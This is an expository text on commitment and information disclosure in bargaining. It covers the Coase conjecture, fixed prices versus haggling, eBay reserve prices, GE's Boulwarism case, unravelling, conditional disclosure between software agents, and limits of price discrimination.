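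The simulation produced an even split partly because Nowak and colleagues did not let any player demand more as a responder than he kept for himself as a proposer. They note that without this restriction, proposers who knew thresholds perfectly would end up offering almost the whole sum. Visible thresholds by themselves therefore favour responders who demand more, and an even split requires some other limit on those demands.

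Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, removed the restriction and let proposers see a responder's threshold with a fixed probability. Proposers could also raise their usual offer to match a high threshold, and their willingness to do so could evolve. When proposers always see the threshold, responders make the demands and proposers do better by meeting them, the reverse of the game in which proposers never see it. Thresholds also rise when proposers see them only some of the time. Proposers then offer more even when they cannot see the threshold, because more responders would refuse a low offer.

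Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that responders with high thresholds want proposers to know their thresholds, while those with below-average thresholds do not. The researchers therefore expect the visibility of thresholds to evolve, although their model keeps it fixed.

They also compared several evolutionary models with laboratory data. If refusing an offer never brought a benefit, the lowest thresholds should be the most common, even if people made mistakes. But in the pooled experiments, fewer people set a threshold below 25 percent of the sum than between 25 and 50 percent. This result counts against models in which refusal only costs money. It fits the idea that a known willingness to refuse was once beneficial, but it doesn't show that this is how people came to refuse low offers.

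Van Schoor raises a different problem with the two-offer model. If everyone makes high offers, proposers can't find out who would accept a low one. Lenient responders then earn as much as tough ones and can multiply unnoticed until low offers become profitable again. He finds that a little random variation in behaviour solves this, because proposers then still make a few low offers.

The two-offer model also does not explain how tough responders could get started in a population where low offers are normal. Van Schoor therefore lets proposers learn who has refused a low offer as well as who has accepted one. Where low offers are normal, a responder has many chances to show that she will refuse them, and proposers who hear about it can offer her more. With both kinds of information, roughly equal divisions can emerge even where nobody made them before.

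## Does a seller gain by publishing a fixed price?

A seller who posts a price publishes his acceptance threshold. In the earlier example of evenly spread valuations, the valuations run from 0 to 1 when measured in hundreds of dollars. If each buyer wants one unit and the good costs the seller nothing, his best price is 1/2. Half the buyers accept it, so he earns an average of 1/4 per buyer.

A price tag shows only today's price. Once the buyers who value the good above 1/2 have bought it at 1/2, the remaining buyers' valuations run from 0 to 1/2, and the seller would rather sell to some of them at 1/4 than sell nothing more. He would like buyers to believe that his policy is to charge 1/2 now and never less, but the promise never to charge less is hard to keep.

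### A seller who cannot bind himself

Suppose there are two periods, and buyers and the seller both have a discount factor of 0.9. If buyers never expected a price cut, the seller could charge about 0.645 in the first period and 0.323 in the second, earning 0.323 per buyer, well above 1/4.

Buyers who foresee the price cut compare buying now with waiting. Let *v* be the valuation of the buyer who is just willing to buy in the first period. Everyone with a higher valuation also buys, so the remaining valuations are spread evenly from 0 to *v*, and the seller's best second price is *v*/2. The buyer with valuation *v* gains *v* − *p* by buying at the first price *p*, while waiting is worth 0.9(*v* − *v*/2) = 0.45*v* to her. The two are equal when *p* = 0.55*v*.

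The seller's profit is then 0.55*v*(1 − *v*) from the first period plus 0.9*v*²/4 from the second. It peaks at *v* ≈ 0.846, which gives a first price of about 0.465, a second price of about 0.423 and a profit of about 0.233. A buyer with a valuation of 0.8 would have paid a binding price of 0.5, but now she turns down 0.465 because she knows the price will fall to 0.423.

The seller's commitment value in this example is about 0.017, or 7 percent of what he could have earned. The buyers worked out the schedule of price cuts from what the seller would want to do later, without anyone showing it to them.

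### The Coase conjecture

The loss is small because the seller gets only one chance to cut the price. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist who sells a durable good and can keep lowering its price loses nearly all his market power, a claim now called the Coase conjecture.

Without a last period, the same calculation gives a first price of *s*/(1 + *s*) and a seller's profit of half that, where *d* is the discount factor from one price to the next and *s* = √(1 − *d*).

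| Discount factor | First price | Profit per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.120 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 0.031 | 0.015 |

A binding price of 1/2 would earn 0.25 in every row. The discount factor is closer to 1 when people are more patient, and also when the seller can change his price more often, because the wait for the next cut is then shorter. A seller who can change his price every minute is therefore worse off than one who prints a catalogue once a year.

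The conjecture assumes that the good lasts, each buyer wants only one, and no new buyers arrive. It also assumes that the seller can produce any number of units at a constant cost per unit. Buyers must foresee his price cuts, and how long they wait must depend on the current price, not on his past actions. Without that last condition, there are other equilibria in which the seller keeps his price up because a single cut would make buyers expect the price to collapse. The price falls to cost only if some buyers value the good at barely more than cost. If every buyer valued it at 0.3 or more, the price would stop at 0.3.

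A seller can make a fixed price credible by making price cuts expensive for himself. Suppose he sells to the upper half of buyers at 1/2 and promises to refund them the difference if he ever charges less. A cut to 0.4 would bring in 0.04 from new buyers and cost him 0.05 in refunds. Buyers know he won't make the cut, so they have no reason to wait. Like the bet that Schelling's house buyer made with a third party, the refund promise makes a concession unprofitable.

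### Why a firm price beats haggling

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, found that a seller who can commit to any selling procedure earns the most by quoting each buyer one price and sending her away if she refuses. He could instead commit to a procedure with counteroffers, random price cuts or second chances, but none of these would earn him more. The result assumes that buyers arrive one at a time, care only about their average gain and know what the seller has committed to.

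Haggling could let a seller charge eager buyers more than reluctant ones, but it can earn him less than a fixed price because some eager buyers will wait for a lower offer. Suppose he asks 0.6 and announces that if the buyer refuses, he will toss a coin to decide whether to offer her 0.4 or end the negotiation. If buyers ignored the possible second offer, everyone with a valuation above 0.6 would pay 0.6, half of those between 0.4 and 0.6 would pay 0.4, and he would earn 0.28. But a buyer with a valuation of 0.7 gains 0.1 by accepting and an average of 0.15 by refusing. Only buyers with valuations above 0.8 accept the first price, so he earns 0.20, less than the 0.25 from a fixed price of 1/2.

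Riley and Zeckhauser's proof covers every such scheme at once. Let *H*(*v*) be the probability that a buyer with valuation *v* ends up with the good. It can't fall as *v* rises, because a buyer with a higher valuation has more reason to choose a response that makes a sale likely. With evenly spread valuations, the seller's profit is the average of *H*(*v*)(2*v* − 1) over all buyers. The term 2*v* − 1 equals *v*, the most the seller could get from this buyer, minus 1 − *v*, which reflects what he gives up to buyers with higher valuations, who could respond as she does and pay less. The term is negative below 1/2 and positive above, so the seller does best by selling to every buyer above 1/2 and to none below, which a fixed price of 1/2 achieves. The coin toss gives every buyer between 0.4 and 0.8 the good half the time, which is too often for those below 1/2 and too seldom for those above.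 A single cut-off is also best for other spreads of valuations.

"Fixed" here means that the seller doesn't change the price for a given buyer, though he may quote the next buyer a different one. A seller with one item and one remaining buyer should ask 0.5. If he can keep bringing in new buyers at a cost of *c* each, he should ask about 1 − √*c*, which is 0.9 when *c* is 0.01.

### When haggling wins

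Riley and Zeckhauser expect haggling where sellers can't commit to a price. Their example is a motorist who walks into an antique shop on a back road and refuses the first price. A large store with an established name can claim that a discount would ruin its reputation, but the shop's owner can hardly do so, since she and the motorist will probably never meet again. They offer this as a conjecture backed by anecdotes. They also note that the ideal policy, for a seller who can get away with it, is to call the price inflexible and then lower it when a sale would otherwise fail, which requires hiding the real policy from most buyers.

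The answer also depends on whether the buyer is risk-averse. In the coin-toss example, the buyer with a valuation of 0.7 chooses between a certain gain of 0.1 and an even chance of 0.3. If she dislikes risk enough, the seller's threat to send her away gets her to pay 0.6. In *Possibly Final Offers*, an offer that may or may not be the last can beat a firm price if the buyer with the higher valuation is risk-averse, but not if buyers are risk-neutral. One of the paper's cases is a takeover in which the bidder firmly announced a final offer and then raised its payment in shares by a further 10 percent.

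A seller may also gain by going back to a buyer who refused. In one of Riley and Zeckhauser's examples, there are two buyers, each of whom values the good at 50, 75 or 100 dollars with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the seller can't go back, he does best to ask the first buyer for 75 dollars and the second for 50, which earns him 68.75 on average. If he can go back, he asks the first for 87.50 and the second for 75, and offers the good to the first for 50 if both refuse. A first buyer who values the good at 100 gains 12.50 by accepting the initial price. If she waits, the other buyer takes the good three times in four, which leaves her a one-in-four chance of gaining 50, also worth 12.50 on average. The seller's average rises to 73.44 dollars. If there is an unlimited supply of buyers whose valuations follow a known distribution, the seller gains nothing by going back.

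The model leaves out one familiar reason to haggle. Buyers value their time differently, so a seller might use a slow negotiation to find out who will sit through it for a discount.

### Public and secret reserve prices

Some field evidence on visible thresholds comes from auctions, where a seller can set a reserve price, the lowest price he will accept. On eBay, he could publish it as the minimum bid or keep it secret. If he kept it secret, bidders learned only whether they had reached it.

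Katkar and Reiley (2007), in *Public versus Secret Reserve Prices in eBay Auctions*, auctioned 50 matched pairs of Pokémon cards, putting a secret reserve on one card in each pair and an equally high public minimum bid on the other. The secret reserve made a sale less likely, discouraged serious bidders and lowered the expected price. Since the threshold was the same in both groups, the difference came from whether bidders could see it. The experiment did not test whether a high threshold earns more than a low one, and bidders on inexpensive cards may be quicker to move on than bidders on a house.

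The number of bidders can be a misleading measure of how a public price floor affects the seller. *The Effect of Different Reserve Prices on Auction Outcomes* describes an eBay experiment with identical 20-dollar Starbucks gift cards, in which every kind of price floor reduced the number of bidders, public reserves most noticeably. But some of the people a public floor turns away would never have paid that much, so the seller loses little without them.

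Secrecy can help when bidders are unsure what the object is worth. Vincent (1995), in *Bidding off the Wall*, constructed an auction in which the object has the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder has only a clue to it. A secret reserve attracts more bidders, whose bids tie the final price more closely to the object's value, and the seller earns more on average. In *Reserve Price Signaling With Public Information* (2026), a study of online car auctions, the reserve is also a clue, because the seller knows more about the car than the bidders do. Sellers who try to signal quality through the reserve earn less and are less likely to sell. Simulations based on the auction data suggest that secret reserves would improve both outcomes. That is an estimate from a model, whereas Katkar and Reiley ran real auctions with both public and secret reserves. The two results are compatible, though,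 because buyers have a harder time judging a used car than a trading card.

### Cars without haggling

Some car dealers have given up negotiation. According to Fortune's *Car buyers are still waiting for the no haggle revolution* (2014), the longest and most extensive attempt was General Motors' Saturn brand, which operated from 1990 to 2009. It worked at first because Saturn dealers had exclusive territories and the cars were in demand. When demand fell, dealers kept to the official price but hid discounts in generous trade-ins. A seller who fixes one term of a deal can still concede on another, and a buyer who knows this can still hold out for a better deal.

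Toyota Canada began a no-haggle scheme in 2000 and had extended it throughout British Columbia by 2002. Zeng, Dasgupta and Weinberg (2016), in *The competitive implications of a “no-haggle” pricing strategy when others negotiate*, treated it as a natural experiment because competing manufacturers still negotiated. Jalopnik's *Is A 'No-Haggle' Car Dealership Really No-Haggle?* reports that the scheme did not bring prices down. This fits the theory that a firm price favours the seller, but the scheme also required every dealer to charge the same price for each model. That stopped Toyota dealers from undercutting one another, which could keep prices up even if committing to a price had no effect on bargaining.

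Buyers may also pay more because they dislike haggling. Jalopnik cites a 2025 study in which consumers would pay over $1,100 extra on a $20,000 car to avoid haggling. They would be paying for convenience, so a dealer would collect this premium even from buyers who thought they could get a discount by asking.

*When to haggle, when to hold firm?* estimates what used-car dealers would have earned under the pricing format they did not choose. Most dealers seem to have chosen the format that suited them better, and fixed prices tend to suit dealers with more market power and many models. The data contained only list prices, so the negotiated discounts are also estimates. If dealers choose the format that suits them, a simple comparison of fixed-price dealers with those who haggle will not show what a given dealer would gain by switching.

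No-haggle prices change over time. Zettelmeyer separated the part of predicted new-car prices that depends on the dealer's stock from the part that depends on the buyer's demographic characteristics. Stock accounted for 74 percent of the two parts combined at no-haggle dealers and 49 percent at traditional ones. Moving from a shortage to an average stock lowered prices by about 1 percent, or 250 dollars on the average car. So a no-haggle dealer mainly promises to charge customers the same price on the same day, while Coase's seller needs to promise that the price won't fall later.

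### General Electric's first and final offer

An employer can also publish a fixed price for labor. General Electric did so with great success, but in *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit ruled that the company had broken the law.

General Electric (GE) gave in to a crippling strike in 1946 and later called the settlement a "debacle". Lemuel Boulware, a GE vice-president, then devised a new approach, which critics called Boulwarism. The company asked local managers what workers wanted, costed the proposals, and put together a single "fair, firm offer". It advertised the offer to employees and the public in plant newspapers, in letters, and on radio and television. GE said it would change the offer if the union pointed out facts the company had overlooked, but not because the union disagreed or went on strike.

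In 1960 GE was bargaining with the International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers, which represented about 70,000 of GE's 250,000 employees. GE showed the union its offer on August 29. The union's negotiators asked GE to hold back the publicity until they had time to suggest changes, but GE published the offer the next day. A month later the union proposed moving some of the money into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to GE. GE's chief negotiator replied that "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date". The union struck on October 2 and capitulated on October 22, signing the contract before it had seen the full wording.

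The publicity worked as a commitment in the way Schelling described. GE staked its reputation on not changing its offer, and the union saw this and gave way. But American law requires employers and unions to bargain in good faith. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces this duty, ruled against GE in 1964, and the court upheld the ruling by two votes to one.

All three judges agreed that GE had acted unlawfully by withholding cost information and by dealing with local branches behind the national negotiators' backs, but they disagreed over whether its conduct as a whole amounted to bad faith. Judge Irving Kaufman held that an employer may not combine take-it-or-leave-it bargaining with such widely publicised firmness that he is "himself unable to alter a position once taken". He added that an employer may still speak to its workers during negotiations and open with its best offer,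 and that it need not make concessions. But it may not destroy its own ability to make them, and that inability is what gives a commitment its bargaining power.

Judge Sterry Waterman, who agreed with Kaufman, thought a company may tell workers what it is offering, that it thinks the terms are fair, and that it sees no reason to change them now, but may not advertise that it never changes an offer under union pressure.

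Judge Henry Friendly dissented. He pointed out that GE had changed its offer several times, for example by adding an option to reopen wage talks in 1962, so it could still change its position. The labour statute also protects employers' freedom to express their views and says that the duty to bargain does not require concessions. He worried that the ruling would also apply to unions. A union that wins a good contract from one employer and announces that it will accept no less from the others has limited its own flexibility just as much, and nobody had thought that illegal. By the time the court ruled, GE's unions had called a strike in another round of negotiations, partly over a new "fair, firm offer".

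## Is revealing a strategy different from revealing a valuation?

General Electric published what it would offer but kept its cost figures from the union. Publishing a strategy and publishing the valuation or cost behind it can have opposite effects on a bargainer's earnings. We can compare the two in the earlier posted-price example, where the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the good costs the seller nothing, and the seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

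### One buyer in three situations

If the seller knows only the distribution of valuations, he charges 1/2. The buyer accepts half the time and gains 1/4 on average when she does, so her expected gain is 1/8.

If he knows her valuation, he charges exactly that and she gains nothing.

Now suppose he doesn't know her valuation, but she has publicly committed to paying at most *k*, where *k* is below 1/2. He earns nothing by asking for more than *k*. At any price *p* up to *k*, his expected profit is *p*(1 − *p*), which rises until *p* reaches 1/2, so he asks for *k*. She buys with probability 1 − *k* and gains (1 − *k*)/2 on average when she does, so her expected gain is (1 − *k*)²/2. With a cap of 0.1, her expected gain is 0.405, more than three times what it is without a cap.

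| What the seller knows | Price | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of valuations | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Her valuation | her valuation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spread, and a binding cap of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.09 |
| Her valuation, and a binding cap of 0.1 | her valuation or 0.1, whichever is lower | 0.405 | 0.095 |

The last row shows that a buyer with a binding cap loses nothing if the seller also learns her valuation. He still can't charge more than 0.1. Buyers with valuations below 0.1, who didn't buy before, now pay their full valuation and still gain nothing.

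The cap is the same whether she values the good at 0.2 or at 0.9, so the seller learns nothing about her valuation by reading it. Her choice of cap reveals nothing either, even if she makes it after learning her valuation, because every buyer wants the lowest cap at which the seller will still sell. In this example, that cap is barely above zero whatever the buyer's valuation.

A cap that depends on the buyer's valuation can reveal that valuation. If the buyer binds herself to pay at most half of what the good is worth to her, a seller who sees a cap of 0.3 can work out that her valuation is 0.6. He still can't charge her more than 0.3, so revealing her valuation doesn't raise the price in this sale. But if she later wants the same good from another seller and has no binding cap there, that seller can charge her 0.6.

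### Where a cap fails

Suppose a buyer with a cap of 0.1 values the good at 0.8, and the seller asks for 0.15. By refusing, she would give up a gain of 0.65, so a cap that she can drop won't stop him from asking for 1/2 as before. The more she values the good, the more tempted she is to drop the cap. For the cap to hold at every valuation, she would need a bet like the one Schelling's house buyer made, and she would have to lose at least 0.9 on it if she paid more than her cap.

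A cap can also be too low if the seller has another customer. Suppose he has only one unit, and a second buyer with the same spread of valuations and no cap is waiting. He can expect 1/4 from the second buyer by asking for 1/2, so he would rather turn the first buyer away than sell at 0.1. The first buyer therefore has to raise her cap to just above 1/4. That cap still gives her an expected gain of about 0.28, compared with 0.07 without a cap, when the seller would ask her for 0.625.

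A production cost above the cap has the same effect, and the buyer may not know the cost. If the cost is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, a cap close to zero gets her 0.25 on average, because half the time nobody will sell to her. A cap just above 0.2 gets her about 0.32, because she can always buy, although she pays more than she needs to when the cost is zero.

### What a seller learns by running a copy

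A software agent may consist of a model that anyone can download and private instructions that contain its owner's valuation. A seller who has only the model can learn how it turns valuations into decisions by telling it that the good is worth 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 and seeing which prices it accepts. If it accepts any price up to the valuation in its instructions, he still knows nothing about this buyer's valuation, so he asks for 1/2. If it refuses to pay more than 0.1 even when told that the good is worth 0.9, he asks for 0.1.

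If the seller can run the model with the buyer's own instructions, he can find her acceptance threshold without reading them. He offers a copy of her agent the good at a price of 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on its answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten trials give him the threshold to within a thousandth. If the agent pays up to its valuation, he has found the valuation. If its policy is to pay no more than 0.1 whatever the good is worth, he learns only that the valuation is at least 0.1.

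DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that an agent that shares its code to prove its strategy may also reveal its private information. They suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, so that an agent can show one without the other.

### Unravelling

A buyer may also choose to prove something about her valuation. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that people who can prove what they know may end up revealing all of it.

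Suppose each seller knows the quality of his goods and can prove it at no cost. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no seller proved anything, buyers would pay 0.5, so every seller with quality above 0.5 would prove it. Buyers would then pay only 0.25 for unproven goods, so sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would prove their quality too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has no reason to prove his quality.

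It can fail if some sellers have no evidence, if proof is costly, or if buyers don't draw the right conclusion from silence. It can also fail if buyers can't adjust their response in small steps. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026), a buyer in effect chooses only whether to buy, and she buys if she expects a quality of at least 3/4. Sellers with a quality above 1/2 can choose to prove only that. Their average quality is 3/4, so she buys from all of them, including one with a quality of 0.6 who would have lost the sale by proving the exact figure.

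Unravelling also need not happen when the person who sees the evidence sets the price. A responder who proves a threshold of 80 dollars in the ultimatum game gets 80 dollars, but a buyer who proves her valuation is charged exactly that amount, which leaves her no better off than if she hadn't bought. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain in *From Design to Disclosure* that no buyer gains by fully revealing her valuation, so nobody has a reason to start the unravelling.

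Buyers may still reveal everything. If the seller assumes that anyone who stays silent has a valuation of 1, he asks silent buyers for 1, so disclosing leaves them no worse off than staying silent. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, studied buyers who face a monopolist and can prove either their exact valuation or nothing. They found that this option never makes any buyer better off than having no way to disclose, and that it can eliminate buyers' entire gain.

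### Proving part of a valuation

A buyer can do better if she can prove that her valuation lies in a certain range. Suppose she proves that it is below 1/2. The seller then asks for 1/4, and she gains if her valuation is above 1/4. If it is lower, she can prove that it is below 1/4, and he asks for 1/8. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman show that this pattern can continue indefinitely. Buyers above 1/2 pay 1/2, as they would have without any proof, those between 1/4 and 1/2 pay 1/4, and so on. Every buyer gets the good. The buyer's expected gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6, and the seller's profit from 1/4 to 1/3.

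*Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions* (Glode, Opp and Zhang, 2018) gives a more general result. In its main model, the buyer commits to a disclosure plan before she learns her valuation. The seller sees what the plan discloses and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer's best plan always discloses some but not all of her information, and the two always trade when there are gains from doing so.

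Suppose a buyer's disclosure plan sometimes leads the seller to ask a price that drives her away, even though he could have sold to her at a profit. She can change the plan so that he also learns whether her valuation is below that price. If it isn't below, he asks the same price as before, because he never expected to sell to the buyers he has just ruled out. If it is below, he asks for less, and she sometimes buys and gains. The buyer can therefore improve any plan that prevents a profitable trade. Full disclosure can't be her best plan either, because it leaves her with no gain.

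In one of their examples, buyers' valuations are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and the good is worth 0.5 to the seller. Without disclosure, he asks for 1.25 and a quarter of buyers refuse. If the buyer lets him learn only whether her valuation is above or below 1.25, he asks for 1.25 when it is above and 1 when it is below, and everyone buys. Her expected gain rises from about 0.28 to 0.31, his rises from 0.56 to 0.69, and their combined gain rises by 19 percent.

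The plan has to reveal more when there is less to gain from trade. If the good is worth 1.25 to the seller, the buyer has to divide the valuations just above 1.25 into finer and finer ranges, because he would otherwise be tempted to ask for too much.

Glode and colleagues assume that anyone can check a disclosure afterwards, and that courts or regulators punish false ones. A buyer who chooses what to disclose after learning her valuation can then reach an efficient result. But Ali, Kleiner and Zhang show that voluntary disclosure has many equilibria in this setting, some of which leave her worse off than if disclosure were impossible. Glode and colleagues rule out the inefficient equilibria with two standard restrictions on what the players may believe.

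In the example where valuations run from 0 to 1, disclosure can give the buyer an expected gain of at most 1/4. The seller can always ignore her evidence and ask for 1/2, which guarantees him an expected profit of at least 1/4, and the two can gain at most 1/2 together on average. A binding cap of 0.1 gives her 0.405 because the seller can no longer sell to her at 1/2.

### Disclosure on conditions

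A buyer who discloses her valuation first has to trust the seller not to use it against her. DiGiovanni and Clifton studied what happens if she can make disclosure depend on what he has committed to do. Their model works as follows:

1. Each player learns some private information, called her type.
2. All players submit a device at the same time. A device is a rule that can depend on the devices the others have submitted.
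3. Each device determines which other players learn its owner's type. The type it discloses has to be the true one.
4. Each device chooses an action for its owner, using the types it has received and a random signal that all players share.

In the equilibrium they construct, each player's device discloses her type only to players who have submitted the prescribed device. If everyone has, the devices carry out an agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others share their types with each other but not with her, and punish her as severely as they can.

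In the pricing example, the buyer's device could disclose her valuation only to a seller whose device is bound to charge half of it, and buy from no other seller. If both submit these devices, they always trade, and each gains 1/4 on average. If she simply told the seller her valuation, she would gain nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs players could get in equilibrium. A set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium exactly when it is feasible and "interim individually rational". Feasible means that some joint plan produces it on average. Interim individually rational means that every player, whatever her type, expects at least as much as she could get if the others kept her payoff as low as they could and she didn't know their types. A player who submits the wrong device therefore can't expect to gain by it.

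An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges also required the outcome to be incentive compatible, meaning that nobody gains by pretending to be another type. The half-price deal is not incentive compatible, because a buyer who values the good at 0.8 could claim to value it at 0.2 and pay 0.1 instead of 0.4. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the requirement because disclosed types are always true. This matters when the seller's cost is also private, because requiring incentive compatibility can then prevent some worthwhile trades, as Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983.

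### When only conditional disclosure works

*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, uses a dispute between two countries over territory as its main example. The figures here are only illustrative. The territory is worth 100. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they go to war, which costs each side 10. Country 2 has a 70 percent chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30 percent chance if it is weak. Country 1 thinks a strong army and a weak one are equally likely.

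A strong country 2 expects to get 60 from a war and a weak one 20. If country 1 offers 60, both types accept and it keeps 40. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when country 2 is weak and fights a war from which it expects 20 when country 2 is strong. If the two types are equally likely, offering 20 gets country 1 an average of 50, which is more than 40, so it offers 20 and a strong country 2 goes to war.

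A strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then offer 60 and also make a sneak attack on the weak point. If the attack reduces country 2's payoff by 15, country 2 ends up with 45, which is less than it expects from war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

With a conditional device, country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offer a share equal to country 2's chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 70 and country 1 keeps 30, each 10 more than it would expect from war. A weak country 2 gets 30 and would like to pass for strong, so the deal needs the inspection as well as the promises.

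Country 2 needs the conditional device only because the same inspection reveals both its strength and its weak point. If a strong country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it would do so. Country 1 would then take a refusal as a sign of weakness, and ordinary unravelling would prevent the war. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents may face the same problem if they have to share a whole neural network to prove one fact about themselves.

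The theorem's devices cooperate only with the exact devices it prescribes, so two agents with equally cooperative but differently written rules would punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore describe a program that simulates the other players' programs and cooperates if they would disclose and keep to the plan. Such programs could simulate each other forever, so with a small probability *ε* each cooperates without checking. An opponent can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of it when *ε* is 1 percent.

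They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough for such arrangements. Even with the right technology, the players would have to settle on one of the many plans the theorem allows. For example, the buyer's device could just as well be set to pay only a tenth of her valuation.

### Agents that inspect and forget

The programs would also need a way to read each other's code without exposing everything in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only what the devices have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to pass on anything else, the box deletes its contents.

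Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study what agents could gain if they could commit to forgetting. They add to a game a move that a player can use once and that the other players can see. After using it, she can no longer tell apart some situations that she could before.

One use of the extra move is in selling information. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but once she has seen it she no longer needs to pay. With the extra move, her agent can read the information, decide what it is worth, and forget it if she doesn't buy.

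The agent could run in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer chip that keeps code and data hidden even from the computer's owner. Outsiders can check which program is running there and whether it deletes what it reads. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which this protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7 percent. They consider such an environment more reliable than a confidentiality agreement, even one written for AI agents, because those agreements are hard to enforce.

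Two bargainers could use the same method to share their valuations without worrying that either will remember them in later deals, but forgetting doesn't protect the buyer in the current sale. If the seller's agent learns that she values the good at 0.8, it can ask for 0.8 before forgetting the figure. The buyer would still need a commitment about the price, such as the seller's promise to charge half her valuation.

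Forgetting can also help sellers. Schlegel and Sun argue that Coase's monopolist could recover some of his market power if he could credibly forget who his buyers were.

All of this depends on complete deletion. An agent could keep a hidden copy unless the hardware prevents it. Researchers have extracted secrets from trusted execution environments by measuring how long operations take and observing which parts of memory a program uses.

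## How much do buyers lose when sellers learn their valuations?

A seller can learn about a buyer's valuation without reading her agent's code or asking her for proof. Online shops estimate what she would pay from her purchase and browsing history, and may then charge her a different price from other customers, which economists call price discrimination. A seller with no competitors who knows her exact valuation can charge her that amount, so she gains nothing from the purchase. If he has only partial information, she may pay more or less than the price he would have posted for everyone.

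### Sorting eighteen buyers

*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013; journal version 2015) works out every division of the gains between buyers and sellers that can result when sellers have partial knowledge of buyers' valuations.

Suppose 18 buyers each want one unit of a good that costs the seller nothing. Six value it at 1 dollar, six at 2 dollars and six at 3 dollars. If the seller must set a single price, he earns 18 dollars by charging 1, 24 by charging 2, and 18 by charging 3. He therefore charges 2 dollars. The buyers who value the good at 3 dollars gain a dollar each, and those who value it at 1 dollar don't buy. Averaged over all 18 buyers, profit is 4/3 dollars and consumer surplus is 1/3 of a dollar. If the seller knows every valuation, he can charge each buyer their full valuation. He then earns 36 dollars, or 2 per buyer, and the buyers gain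 nothing.

Now suppose a company with data on the buyers sorts them into three groups and tells the seller only each buyer's group.

| Group | Buyers who value it at 1, 2, 3 | Revenue at price 1 | Revenue at price 2 | Revenue at price 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| B | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0, 3, 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

The seller can do no better than to charge 1 dollar in group A and 2 dollars in groups B and C. He earns 24 dollars, the same as with a single price. But now everyone buys, so the buyers gain the other 12 dollars. That is 2/3 of a dollar each on average, twice what they gained before. Nobody pays more than 2 dollars, so no buyer is worse off.

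Group A contains two-thirds of the buyers and is made up so that the seller earns the same from it at a price of 1, 2 or 3. This requires half of its members to value the good at 1, a sixth at 2 and a third at 3. Half would then buy at a price of 2 and a third at a price of 3, so the lost sales exactly offset the higher price. The company fills the group in those proportions until it runs out of buyers who value the good at 1. It then forms group B from the remaining buyers in the same way, with a third valuing the good at 2 and two-thirds at 3, until it runs out of buyers who value it at 3. The three buyers left over form group C.

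Because the seller is indifferent, he could also charge 3 in groups A and B. He would still earn 24 dollars, but half the buyers would not buy and the rest would gain nothing. The company can avoid this at a small cost by moving one buyer with a valuation of 3 out of group A and combining everyone outside that group into a second group. The seller then strictly prefers to charge 1 in the first group and 2 in the second, which earns him 25 dollars and leaves the buyers with a gain of 11.

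Three limits hold however the company sorts the buyers. The buyers' total gain can't be negative, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than he would by charging everyone the same price, because he can ignore what he has learned. And the buyers and seller together can't gain more than the good's value to the buyers minus the cost of making it. Bergemann and colleagues proved that every division of the gains within these limits is possible, whatever the distribution of valuations.

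Their proof needs only the three extreme cases. Here, the seller gets 24 dollars and the buyers get 12, the seller gets 24 and the buyers get nothing, or the seller gets 36 and the buyers get nothing. Any other permitted division is a weighted average of these, which the company can produce by splitting the buyers at random into groups and applying a different one of these cases to each group.

### Who chooses what the seller learns

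The result leaves open which division will occur. That depends on who controls the information and what they want from it. In the market of 18 buyers, the possibilities include these:

| Who decides | Seller's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so the seller knows only the spread of valuations | 24 | 6 |
| The seller, who learns every valuation | 36 | 0 |
| A data company that favours the buyers | 24 | 12 |
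| Buyers who can prove a range for their valuation, at best | 30 | 6 |
| Buyers who limit what they learn themselves, at best | 18 | 18 |

A company that sells its data has reason to sell as much as it can, which pushes the result toward the second row. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a company that wanted to help consumers, perhaps under pressure from regulators, could aim for the third row. It would have to infer buyers' valuations from its data, because they would not report them truthfully. In the sorting above, buyers who value the good at 1 always pay 1, while those who value it at 2 pay an average of 1.67 and those who value it at 3 pay an average of 1.33, so everyone would claim to value it at 1.

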